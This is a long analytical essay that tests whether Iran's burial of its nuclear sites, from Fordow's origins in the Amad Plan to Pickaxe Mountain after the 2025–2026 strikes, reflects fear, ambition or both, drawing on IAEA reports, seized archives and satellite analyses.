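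The stated aim of increasing deterrence supports neither reading by itself. On 30 June 2015, two weeks before Iran concluded its nuclear agreement with the major powers, Khamenei announced the policies for the next national development plan (Al-Monitor, 2015). According to the Kashmir Observer, the policies called for more missile capability to strengthen deterrence and for civil defence at critical sites. A security-seeking state with a weak air force would want both, since missiles deter an attacker only if they survive a first strike. An expansionist state would also want both, to threaten its neighbours without fearing retaliation. Glaser's category of a state that is both fearful and ambitious may fit this evidence better than either simple model. The doctrine's history shows considerable fear, while the strikes abroad and the help to Hezbollah leave ambition a serious possibility.

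The Irish Times article suggests that the 2026 war has made the fear harder to ease. A regime insider said Iran's leaders had concluded that "building trust is a meaningless strategy" and that only strength could deter. Another person close to the regime said the Guards had gained standing because they kept launching missiles until the ceasefire. If both are right, the bombing has strengthened the people least likely to believe a promise of restraint.

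Jalali gives the same explanation for the nuclear sites as for the missile bases. In the November 2025 interview, he said that "the shadow of war" had been present from the start, and that Iran had therefore decided to put sensitive nuclear facilities under mountains. Observers can compare this explanation with years of international inspection for the nuclear sites, but not for the missile bases.

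## Fordow, where Iran's explanation meets contrary evidence

Jalali says Iran put its nuclear plants under mountains because of the threat of war. Iran was already giving this explanation in autumn 2009, in two letters about Fordow. Fordow is the best place to check it, because inspectors entered the plant within weeks and Israel later seized documents about its origins.

Iran sent the first letter on 21 September to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Iran wrote that it had decided to build a new pilot plant to enrich uranium to no more than 5 per cent, and cited its right to protect sensitive facilities with "passive defense systems". It gave few details. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that Iran had been building a secret enrichment plant near the city of Qom.

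In its second letter, of 28 October, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) quotes at length, Iran wrote that growing threats of attack had led it to prepare "contingency centers" for various organisations. Natanz was among the threatened targets, it said, so the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), the civilian body in charge of enrichment, asked the Passive Defence Organization for one of these centres so that enrichment could continue if Natanz was attacked. According to the letter, the AEOI received Fordow in the second half of 2007 and began building a "contingency enrichment plant" there. CBS News reported that the AEOI's head, Ali Akbar Salehi, told a news conference that Iran had chosen a place at the base of a mountain, beside a military site, for protection from air attack.

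Iran's dates also helped its legal position. Under Code 3.1, which Iran had accepted in 2003, a state must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. In March 2007 Iran announced that it was returning to an older version of the rule, which requires notice only 180 days before nuclear material enters the plant. A decision in the second half of 2007 would have come after that announcement. Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* quotes President Ahmadinejad's claim that Iran had given 18 months' notice and deserved appreciation. The IAEA held that no state can suspend the rule by itself, so Iran was late even by its own dates.

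### What the satellite images leave open

At meetings in October, the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several governments had also given the agency detailed information on the plant's design, which matched what inspectors found. The same governments alleged that design work had started in 2006. Joshua Pollack wrote in *Modified Limited Hangout @ Qom, MNSR* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that nobody believed Iran's account of when construction started.

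The images alone do not contradict Iran. In its letter Iran called Fordow one of several "constructed and prepared centers", so some of the digging must have come before the AEOI received the site. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2010) reports that Iran repeated the point on 2 December, writing that the location "originally was considered as a general area for passive defence contingency shelters". A picture of a tunnel entrance cannot show when Fordow became an enrichment plant, which matters because a state does not have to tell nuclear inspectors about an ordinary military shelter. American officials had the same difficulty. One told reporters, in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), that at a very early stage such a facility "could have multiple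 uses".

The 2002 start predates Khamenei's order on passive defence and the organisation that supposedly allocated Fordow, both of which date from 2003, so the organisation cannot have started the tunnels. But it could have inherited them, since Iran had been digging missile bunkers for a decade. The alleged design work in 2006 challenges Iran's account more directly, although the allegation rests on intelligence that the governments concerned did not publish. The agency asked for the original drawings and access to the designers, either of which might have settled the matter, but Iran had provided neither by February 2010.

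### The Amad archive

Much stronger evidence emerged after Israel seized an archive of Iranian documents in Tehran in early 2018. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) uses them to trace Fordow to the Amad Plan, a secret programme to make nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. A table from 2002 gives October 1999 as the start of Amad's centrifuge project. Planners had scheduled work on the main enrichment plant to start in September 2001 and finish by March 2004, but the table still put progress at zero. A photograph of support buildings at the plant, code-named Al Ghadir, dates from 2004 or earlier and matches satellite images of Fordow. *It Fits! Qom Site Layout* (Albright and Pabian, 2018) had already matched a tunnel drawing from the archive to Fordow's entrances.

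Other documents concern the plant's purpose. Under an undated draft agreement, which Israeli officials place in about 2001, the defence ministry would take over from the AEOI the task of enriching uranium from 3 per cent to over 90 per cent. Because most of the separation happens early in enrichment, starting from 3 per cent would have roughly tripled the plant's output. Another document implies an output of about 30 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two weapons.

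An early sketch shows 18 cascades, which are groups of linked centrifuges. Albright and colleagues think twelve of them would enrich uranium from 3 to 20 per cent, four from 20 to 60, and two from 60 to 90. In 2009 Iran declared only 16 cascades, and the missing two appear to be the ones for the last step. A diplomat told Crail (*IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*) that Iranian officials had given inspectors evidence that nobody had designed the tunnel for enrichment, namely that they had changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade to fit it. The sketch weakens this argument because it shows that Amad's planners were already trying out ways to fit cascades into the same long, narrow hall.

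Israel is not a neutral source for this material. Its officials chose what to show, and Albright and colleagues learned some important details, including the plant's expected output, from Israeli briefings. A forger could have copied the tunnel entrances and the 2002 date from material that had been public since 2009. The 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), completed more than ten years before Israel seized the archive, provides better support. It judged that Iran had run a nuclear weapons programme until 2003, and it counted secret enrichment work as part of that programme.

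If the documents are genuine, Iran's statement that Fordow began as a general shelter is false. The 2007 date Iran gives for the handover to the AEOI could still be true, because the archive contains nothing about Fordow's fate after Iran reorganised the Amad Plan in 2003. The site may have stood unfinished until the AEOI took it over. Albright and colleagues call the 2007 date deliberately false, but the documents contradict it only if it is meant as the date when Iran first set out to build an enrichment plant there.

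### American threats in 2006 and 2007

Gareth Porter, an investigative journalist, made the fullest case for Iran's account in Common Dreams (2009). In December 2006 American media reported that a second aircraft carrier group was going to the Persian Gulf as a message to Iran. In February 2007 The Washington Post reported that an aide to Vice-President Dick Cheney had told a foreign diplomat that an attack that year was "a real possibility". On 27 March the United States began an exercise in the Gulf with two carriers and about 100 aircraft. Two days later Iran suspended the newer version of Code 3.1. Hamidreza Taraghi, a politician in the governing coalition, said Iran should not volunteer information about its nuclear sites because the Americans might misuse it.

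Porter argued that enrichment work at Fordow began only after these threats. The NIE had judged that secret enrichment had probably not restarted by mid-2007, and an American official conceded that US intelligence had not seen construction consistent with an enrichment plant until early 2009. Salehi dated the AEOI's takeover of the site to 2008, later than the date given in Iran's letter.

Taraghi's remark is good evidence of why Iran withheld information, but Porter's case about why Iran built the plant is weaker. Analysts who could see only a tunnel might easily have missed a plan to put centrifuges in it. Two former officials said the discovery of Fordow had undermined the judgement Porter relied on, according to the International Reporting Project's *Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment*. Serving officials denied this in the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*.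 Construction had also resumed in 2006, perhaps months before the second carrier left for the Gulf. Crail attributes the change over Code 3.1 to a new round of United Nations sanctions, which would make the naval exercise a coincidence.

The threats began before 2006. In an earlier article for Common Dreams (2009), Porter cited an Iranian official's claim that Iran had complained to the IAEA as early as 2004 about repeated Western threats to its nuclear sites, and had warned that it would have to respond. This still does not explain the tunnelling of 2002. Porter was writing long before the archive appeared, but the NIE already posed a problem for his case. As Arms Control Wonk (2011) pointed out, anyone who accepts that Iran halted a secret weapons programme must also accept that it had one.

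The result of the timing test depends on which decision the observer dates. Iran may well have finished Fordow, and kept quiet about it, in response to American threats. But if the archive is genuine, Iran had chosen the site for enrichment several years earlier, as part of a project dating from 1999, before the American wars that Iranian officials cite to explain passive defence. Fear could also have prompted the weapons programme, given Iraq's earlier missile attacks, but that would be a different history from the one in Iran's letters.

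Iran announced a suspension of its enrichment activities in November 2003 and began to resume them in January 2006. Tunnelling at Fordow also seems to have slowed in 2004 and 2005, and construction picked up again in 2006. Iran would have had no reason to time work on a general shelter to match its enrichment programme, although the two pauses could have coincided by chance.

### The second hall

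Even if Fordow began as part of a weapons programme, Iran could have changed its purpose by 2009. American officials argued that the plant's roughly 3,000 centrifuges were too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for a bomb or two a year. But an analyst writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* thought the plant, on its own, poorly suited to either commercial or military use. It was also too small to be a convincing backup for Natanz, which Iran had designed for about 50,000 centrifuges.

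Inspectors found more specific evidence inside, but the public has only a second-hand account of it. According to Albright and colleagues, the inspectors who arrived in late October 2009 saw two halls. The pipes in the first were consistent with Iran's declaration that the plant would make low-enriched uranium. In the second, workers were removing all the cascade pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the feed section, where ovens turn solid uranium hexafluoride into gas for the centrifuges. Iranian officials said they were correcting mistakes, because they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens. Two weeks later, all the pipes were gone.

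Some inspectors found this hard to believe of a programme that had already installed more than 8,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The size of the feed section made them more suspicious. Tanks of highly enriched uranium have to be small, because too much of it in one place can start an accidental chain reaction. Tanks of natural uranium are much larger and would not have fitted into the original space. Several inspectors, including centrifuge specialists, suspected Iran had meant the second hall to enrich beyond 20 per cent. Some thought the first hall was meant to take uranium to 20 per cent and the second to take it to 60 and then 90, and that Iran hurriedly converted the plant once others knew about it.

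The IAEA reported none of this at the time. It said publicly that the plant matched Iran's design information and that workers had not yet connected the pipes. In *Summary of Report*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker admit that the inspectors' conclusion is disputed and that some evidence contradicts it, but they still find it the most convincing. The contrary evidence includes a cascade drawing, reportedly from 2007, that shows a plan to make low-enriched uranium at Fordow. Albright and colleagues suggest that Iran may have prepared it as a cover story or had two designs. Both are possible, but Albright and colleagues would surely have treated a 2007 drawing of cascades for weapon-grade uranium as confirmation, so this one should count at least somewhat against the conclusion they favor.

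Making weapon-grade uranium at Fordow would also have required low-enriched uranium. Iran's only known source was Natanz, where inspectors would have noticed a diversion. Iran would therefore have needed either a secret supply, perhaps from abroad, or uranium taken from Natanz during an open breakout. Albright and colleagues rule out neither possibility. In an open breakout, the protection of the rock would have mattered more than secrecy, because Fordow would have had to keep working after inspectors raised the alarm.

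Iran's later declarations added to the suspicion. Between October 2009 and early 2012 it gave the IAEA four different descriptions of the plant's purpose. It first said the plant would enrich uranium to 5 per cent, then added research on newer centrifuges, then switched the planned production to 20 per cent, and finally combined 20 per cent with lower levels. Albright and colleagues think Iran was struggling to find a civilian use for the plant. Part of the change followed a wider shift in policy. Iran had begun enriching to 20 per cent at Natanz in February 2010, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor.

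The contents test points fairly strongly to a weapons purpose under Amad. It points the same way for the 2009 plant, but less firmly, because so much depends on what inspectors inferred from a hall that workers were already dismantling.

### What Iran disclosed, and when

Iran declared Fordow before any government had publicly named it as an enrichment plant, but it is unclear whether Iran did so freely. American officials said Iran had learned that the plant was no longer secret. But when the US government gave written answers about why Iran had revealed the plant, it included the sentence "We do not know." In Common Dreams (2012), Porter drew on the memoir of Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA when Iran declared the plant. A State Department adviser briefed ElBaradei on the site three days after Iran's letter, and explained the delay by saying that the United States "had not been sure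 of the nature of the facility". Porter thought Iran had wanted a stronger position in talks due on 1 October. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, said the evidence that Iran believed it had been discovered was "all circumstantial", but that analysts were suspicious because the letter looked hurried.

Porter also doubted that Iran had ever expected to keep Fordow secret. An exiled opposition group had drawn attention to the tunnels at a press conference in December 2005, and Iran knew that satellites could see the site. But a state can hide a plant's purpose even when the site is visible. American agencies watched Fordow for years before they were confident of what it was. The U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* states that Iran had kept the plant secret from all but the top officials of the AEOI.

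Iran was more open after the announcement. It gave inspectors access to all areas of the plant within five weeks of its letter and let them take photographs and samples. But it was much less open about the plant's past. In a June 2010 letter, published in the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 8 de junio de 2010 recibida de la Misión* (2010), Iran argued that it had no legal duty to answer questions about the plant's chronology and original purpose, and that the agency had no right to interview the companies that had designed and built the plant.

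Fear can explain some of this. Before the disclosure, details of the plant could have helped an attacker, as Taraghi said. Naming designers was also risky after the assassinations of Iranian scientists began in January 2010. Fear explains less well why Iran withheld old drawings from inspectors who had already photographed the cascade pipes. If Iran had really taken over an empty shelter in 2007, those drawings could have supported its account. Iran therefore does badly on the openness test, mainly because of what it refused to show after the plant was disclosed.

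### Fear and the weapons option

One explanation that fits most of this evidence is that Iran built Fordow deep underground because it feared an attack, but built the plant and kept it secret because it wanted the option of making weapons. The evidence of fear goes back to Amad, when early tunnel drawings included traps to absorb blast and debris if bombs hit the entrances, so the planners expected someone to attack the plant.

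The explanation is best supported for 2002 and 2003, when the documents describe a plant for weapon-grade uranium, and is less certain for 2009. Having the option to build a weapon is also different from deciding to build one, and American intelligence still judged in 2009 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. The option does not explain all the secrecy either, since a government that expects air strikes has reason to hide even a peaceful plant.

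Fordow could also have been both the contingency plant described in Iran's letter and a weapons option. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst reasoned that an attacker would bomb Natanz for its military potential, not for the reactor fuel it makes. Backup sites would deter such an attack only if they preserved that potential, which would require enough capacity for a quick breakout. Fordow alone was probably too small for this, but the reasoning shows how a passive-defence plan could include a weapons option without anyone in Tehran seeing a contradiction.

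Fordow is therefore a poor example of the simplest version of the spiral model, in which a frightened state buries a harmless plant and its rivals misread it. It fits Glaser's account better, because he allows that a state can be both frightened and ambitious. Even if every document in the archive is genuine, the extent of Iran's ambition remains uncertain. A bomb meant only to keep the regime in power, which Barak supposed was its purpose, would have needed the same hidden hall as one meant for dominating the region.

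## How Iranian burial changed under agreement and under attack

The evidence on Fordow's origins bears on what Iran wanted in about 2002, but it does not show how Iran would behave if its rivals treated it differently. Comparing what Iran did underground in two periods since 2015 provides some evidence on that, although much else was changing at the same time. Iran first spent a little over two years under an agreement that lifted sanctions, and then faced new sanctions, sabotage and two bombing campaigns.

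### A buried plant with inspectors inside

In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The agreement left Fordow inside its mountain but changed what it contained. *Annex 1 Nuclear Related Commitments*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), barred Iran from enriching uranium or keeping any nuclear material at Fordow for 15 years. Iran had to strip one wing of centrifuges, pipes and mounting blocks, and could keep no more than 1,044 older centrifuges in the other. It also had to remove pipes that could link one cascade to the next and so make it easier to enrich in stages to higher levels. Inspectors could visit daily on request.

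The agreement therefore reduced the risk that usually discourages a threatened state from opening a site, because Iran could show inspectors the hall while the rock above still protected it.

Iran carried out its side of the agreement. By January 2016 it had eliminated 98 per cent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of the total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Albright and Stricker (2018) report in *Previously Identified Iran's New Centrifuge Assembly Workshop* that in summer 2016 inspectors made short-notice visits to at least two sites at Natanz connected with assembling centrifuge rotors. In May 2018 Iran held 123.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, below the limit of 202.8, and the IAEA (2018) found none enriched above the permitted 3.67 per cent. The IAEA also said that year that its inspectors had reached every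 site they needed to visit.

This is the best evidence that Iran would accept limits on a buried site when its rivals offered something in return. It is weaker evidence that Iran had been acting out of fear, because the agreement also brought relief from sanctions. An ambitious government that was short of money might have accepted the same terms. The limits were also temporary. After eight years Iran could start making two advanced types of centrifuge, at up to 200 a year of each. (It promised to store them above ground at Natanz, where an attacker could easily have hit them, but the agreement had broken down by then.)

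### Fordow returns to enrichment

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran waited a year before announcing that it would reduce its own compliance. Its fourth breach was enrichment at Fordow, which began in November 2019. Davenport (2019), in *Iran Newly Breaches Nuclear Deal*, reports that Iran planned to use 696 centrifuges there to enrich to 4.5 per cent, which added about 15 per cent to its enrichment capacity. President Hassan Rouhani said Iran had "no other choice", and offered to return to the limits if it could sell oil and use foreign banks again. On Twitter, he ironically thanked "US policy and its allies" for Fordow's return (The Iran Primer, 2019).

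The order of events fits the spiral reading fairly well, since Iran had complied, the United States punished it anyway, and Iran responded by doing more of what the United States feared. Iran also continued to allow the agreement's additional inspections until February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

Fordow's return also showed the main weakness of leaving a buried plant intact. The centrifuges were already in the hall, and the rock protected them as well as before. *Iran Update June 27 2025* (Moore, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 Fordow was producing nearly 90 per cent of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. An agreement that made Iran fill in the hall would have been much harder to reverse. But Iran would have had to give up its protection before it knew whether the United States would keep its word, and the United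 States left the actual agreement within three years.

### The hall inside the mountain

None of these breaches required a new tunnel. Two years after the American withdrawal, Iran was still assembling centrifuges in a surface building at Natanz. In July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked the building. Iran blamed sabotage, and Israel was the main suspect. That September Ali Akbar Salehi, still head of the AEOI, announced a larger and more modern hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz". He said the decision was "due to the sabotage", according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Building New Production Hall for Centrifuges in Mountains Near Natanz* (2020). In April 2021 he said Iran was working around the clock to move all its sensitive halls into the mountain, as the Institute for Science and International Security recounts.

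The result was Pickaxe Mountain, where construction began in late 2020. Analysts at the Institute have estimated the depth at 80 to 100 metres, and more recently at no less than 100, according to CP24's *What is Pickaxe Mountain, the Iranian nuclear-linked site threatened by Trump?* (2026). News reports usually describe the rock as granite. Scientific American identifies it as andesite, a hard volcanic rock, with bands of limestone. (The magazine also credits the tunnels with a shield of 5,275 feet, which is roughly the height of the peak above sea level and not the thickness of the rock over the tunnels.)

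Iran returned to older tunnels at about the same time. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, describe a complex at Isfahan, built in about 2005, with modifications visible in 2020 and 2021. Another complex, dug beside Pickaxe Mountain in 2007, had looked dormant for more than a decade before Iran slowly reactivated it from about 2020. Iran has never explained the purpose of this second complex. In June 2021 a drone attacked a centrifuge parts factory at Karaj, and Iran then moved manufacturing equipment to Isfahan, possibly into the tunnels. The dates at these sites suggest that the turning point for nuclear burial was 2020 rather than 2018.

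### The wall and the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined the attack on 22 June. Neither country visibly struck Pickaxe Mountain. Rodgers, in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, compared images of the mountain from 30 June and 30 September. He found that Iran had built a security wall around the entire site, and concluded that it had stepped up construction since the strikes.

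Iran had started the wall months before the bombing, although those two images alone would suggest that it was a response. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, report that only portions on the west side were missing in late March, and that Iran had finished the wall by September. They found that work after the war continued at the earlier pace and did not expand. CSIS's later study partly supports them, placing April 2024 to January 2026 in a fairly quiet phase, apart from some changes in late 2025.

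The June strikes therefore cannot explain why Iran began building the wall, but threats of attack might. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Fortifying Buried Nuclear Sites as Talks with US Continue, Report Says*, the United States and Israel were already threatening to attack while Washington negotiated with Tehran.

The clearest changes after the strikes were at the entrances to existing tunnels. In August Iran was laying thick concrete slabs over the entrances to the 2007 complex and burying them in soil. At Isfahan it rebuilt one entrance and placed two thick barriers in front so that a cruise missile could not fly straight in. Vehicles had to curve around them. By February 2026 Iran had buried all three Isfahan entrances and fortified two at Pickaxe Mountain (Delrue 2026, *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions*). American missiles had hit the Isfahan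 entrances in June, so Iran was strengthening the part of the site that had failed.

### Behjatabad and the second war

Iran also began work on a new mountain site, the underground one near Isfahan that Lair studied. It is close to Behjatabad, and its purpose is still unknown. Lair dated the start of construction to January 2026, but Cook reports that the Institute saw building work in December 2025. The site is about 62 kilometres from both the Isfahan nuclear complex and Pickaxe Mountain, and could eventually cover 19 square miles (49 square kilometres). Images from 24 November 2026 show security checkpoints, a perimeter wall, at least four active tunnel entrances and what looks like a storage area for explosives. The Institute described the pace of construction as unusually fast.

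The site's location between two nuclear sites suggests a nuclear purpose, but it would also suit a missile base, which was Lair's guess. Iran started work on the site about six months after one bombing campaign and roughly two months before the next. If it is a missile base, it is weak evidence of how the strikes affected the nuclear programme.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. They bombed Natanz a second time and again did not strike Pickaxe Mountain. CSIS's radar images show more activity on the mountain's roads in 2026 than at any time since construction began. Excavation exposes fresh soil, but the amount of bare soil was falling. The roads and entrances also reflected radar more strongly, which is consistent with concrete and heavy traffic, and Iran was flattening and removing its heaps of excavated rock. CSIS concluded that Iran had largely moved on from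 excavating the tunnels to building inside them and reinforcing the entrances.

In July, *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026) first reported that Israeli intelligence had concluded that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain after the 2025 war. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this, but it saw signs that the site was not ready to enrich uranium: construction was continuous, the only visible vehicles belonged to the builders, and Iran had not tightened security inside the perimeter. These signs do not rule out storage, since a half-finished tunnel can hold crated centrifuges.

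Inspectors could settle the question, but DW (2026) reports that the IAEA has never had access to the site. Iran told the agency in 2021 that it intended to carry out nuclear activities there and has said little since. In September 2025, while his government was barring inspectors, President Masoud Pezeshkian argued that satellite images could not show what was happening at the mountain and called for inspectors to verify it on the ground.

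On 21 July 2026 Trump said the United States would hit the area "pretty soon". Iran's foreign ministry replied the next day that there was no nuclear activity at the mountain. By September Trump had apparently not carried out the threat, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026). In late November he said the United States would "definitely" hit the mountain if it attacked Iran again, but added that it had not seen "any real activity" there recently. Pauly's point about implied promises applies here, because Trump tied the strike to his own decision about the war and not to anything Iran might do at the site. Iran could halt construction and lose the tunnel anyway, so the threat gives it little reason to stop work.

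### Reassurance in the middle of a war

Iran's behaviour under a second agreement counts against the spiral reading. On 17 June 2026 Iran and the United States signed a memorandum under which Iran would "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program". CSIS found that construction at Pickaxe Mountain continued rapidly while the memorandum was in effect. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, took the continued work as a sign that the memorandum was unlikely to produce meaningful limits.

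The work suggests that Iran wanted the site finished whether or not the bombing had paused. But the memorandum was a poor test of reassurance, because a frightened government would still have had good reason to keep pouring concrete. Iran and the United States were still at odds over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump threatened to bomb the mountain five weeks after signing the memorandum. The wording was also unclear about whether "status quo" meant freezing construction or continuing it as before.

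The 2015 agreement was a fairer test of reassurance because it lasted longer, set limits that inspectors could measure and gave Iran substantial benefits. Iran complied with it much better. Yet even under these favourable conditions, reassurance changed what Iran did in its tunnels but did not persuade it to give them up.

### Whether the attacks caused the digging

Good evidence supports the claim that Iran buried and hardened its facilities more after attacks. After the 2020 sabotage, it began digging a hall, perhaps 100 metres deep, to replace the surface building where it had assembled centrifuges. After the 2025 strikes, it reinforced several tunnel entrances and started at least one new underground site.

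It is harder to show that the attacks were the cause. Salehi said so in 2020, and his explanation is plausible, since a government that has just lost a surface building will want the next one somewhere safer. But while the sabotage explains why Iran needed a replacement, and probably why it chose a mountain, it does not explain the size of the new site. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran said the new hall would be able to assemble several thousand centrifuges a year, and they estimate that the tunnels also have room for an enrichment plant. Iran was already expanding enrichment in response to American sanctions, and may have wanted the extra capacity even without the sabotage.

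Iran had also buried nuclear sites before anyone attacked them. It began the tunnels at Fordow by about 2002, eighteen years before the explosion at Natanz. Threats or ambition were enough to start that project and could have started another.

The pace of work at Pickaxe Mountain does not follow the attacks closely either. Activity fell after April 2024, when Iran and Israel began to strike each other's territory openly, and stayed fairly low through the war of June 2025. It rose in January 2026, before the next war began. The stages of an ordinary building project could explain much of this, since crews first dig, then work out of sight, then pave the roads. Anticipation of attacks could explain some of it. According to Iran International, Jalali said that Iran had fully expected the 2025 attacks and had cleared chemicals from its nuclear sites beforehand. If Iran prepares for attacks it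 expects, comparing its behaviour before and after each one will understate their effect.

The 2020 sabotage probably determined where Iran chose to build its new assembly hall. How the later bombing affected nuclear digging is less certain, because most of the visible work was on tunnels Iran had already dug, and the purpose of the main exception is unknown.

### What firmness achieved

None of this means that firmness failed. Before June 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 13 cascades at Fordow, and Moore and colleagues judged that the American bombs had probably destroyed all 13. In a leaked assessment, American analysts concluded with low confidence that the strikes had not collapsed the underground halls. But as ISW's *Iran Update June 25 2025* (2025) pointed out, an attacker can destroy centrifuges without collapsing the halls that house them.

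Five months later Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran could not enrich uranium or make centrifuges in any significant quantity. Its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan was in ruins, and it had not cleared Fordow's tunnel entrances. At Natanz it had scattered 19 large cooling units around the grounds, presumably to protect them from another raid. This meant nothing inside was running. Israel had killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, whose experience will be hard to replace, and new sanctions made it harder to import equipment.

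Advocates of firmness can also point out that deeper tunnels have not yet restored what Iran lost. Pickaxe Mountain was still unfinished after six years of work. A hall under 100 metres of rock is of little use for making a bomb until Iran fills it with working centrifuges, which it has to make or salvage somewhere its enemies are watching.

The main harm has been to outsiders' knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme. In May 2018 inspectors could report Iran's enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. They have not been able to verify the roughly 440 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium since the June 2025 strikes. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency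 still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the agency's board meeting that month.

The 2015 agreement had also removed much of Iran's capacity, with inspectors present. All the enrichment that the bombing ended at Fordow had restarted after the United States withdrew from the agreement. A supporter of the strikes could answer that the agreement's limits would have expired anyway, whereas there is no fixed date by which Iran will have replaced the scientists killed and the factories destroyed. That is a reasonable point about timing, but it depends on the attackers being willing to strike again whenever Iran rebuilds, and CSIS considers bombing Iran every few months unsustainable.

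### Pressure in 2003 and the attack on Osirak

The strongest historical argument for firmness comes from 2003, when Iran halted its dedicated weapons programme. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, attributes the halt to international pressure and the risk of a military attack. American forces had just overthrown the government of neighbouring Iraq, and Iran's leaders could easily imagine being next. On this account, a credible threat stopped the weapons work without Iran being bombed.

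However, the invasion that threatened Iran also removed Saddam Hussein, whose missile attacks had given Iran one of its best reasons to want a bomb. It is difficult to separate the effects of the new threat from those of his removal. Iran also kept the option of building a bomb. It reorganised the programme, reportedly tried to preserve parts of its earlier weapons work, and concentrated on enrichment, which it could defend as civilian. The article calls this hedging, which means deliberately developing the ability to build a bomb without building one. Firmness seems to have changed how Iran pursued the option and how much risk it would take, which is an achievement, though a smaller one than ending its interest in weapons.

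The attack on Iraq turned out worse for Israel. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that stood in the open. Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991.

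Her finding that an attack can both delay a programme and increase the government's desire for a bomb matters for Iran. Which effect is larger depends on what happens during the delay. Iraq had almost ten years with little outside interference, while Israel and the United States attacked Iran again after eight months. But Iran already has highly enriched uranium and past weapons research, so it is more advanced than Iraq was in 1981 and would need less time to use any gap in its enemies' attention.

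### Why fear does not settle Iran's aims

Even if attacks caused all of Iran's recent digging, that would not show that Iran's aims are defensive, because an attack gives a state reason to protect whatever it has, including a weapons programme.

Taleghan 2, a site at the Parchin military complex that was part of the Amad Plan, shows the difference. An attack destroyed it in autumn 2024, and Iran rebuilt it within about a year. Albright and colleagues think a large cylindrical chamber inside could be a vessel for containing high-explosive tests, which are useful for developing a nuclear weapon. Early in 2026 Iran was encasing the building in concrete, apparently before covering it with earth, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *January 2026 Taleghan 2 Update* (2026). Proto Thema reported that the Taleghan facilities were attacked again in March. The 2024 attack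 is the obvious explanation for the concrete, but it doesn't explain why Iran wanted the chamber.

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* describes Iran's goals as a mixture of survival, defence and regional dominance. It also argues that Iran's view of its nuclear programme changed during the regional war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. Until about April 2024, Iranian officials advertised how quickly they could build a bomb, hoping to restrain Israel and the United States. As Iran's allies and missiles proved weaker than expected, its leaders came to see the programme as needing protection. They quietly advanced weapons-related work while trying to lower tensions. Iran's tunnels thus served both its earlier aim of gaining leverage and its later aim of protecting the programme.

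Iran's latest debate about weapons gives the spiral reading more support than the tunnels do. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times in November 2026, reports that more clerics and officials want a bomb after two wars. Sina Toossi, an Iran specialist in Washington, said that advocates of restraint struggled to explain what Iran had gained from staying below the threshold. In September, lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Iran gave up nearly all of its enriched uranium under the 2015 agreement, but RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that it now refuses to send its stock abroad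 under any deal.

Fear of another attack is also discouraging some Iranians from seeking a bomb. Kourosh Ahmadi, a former diplomat, warned in a reformist newspaper that Iran would be more likely to be attacked while it was building one. Pezeshkian and Rouhani still support a peaceful programme. The deterrence reading would predict such caution from at least part of the leadership, so the bombing seems to have strengthened both the argument for a weapon and the argument against trying to build one.

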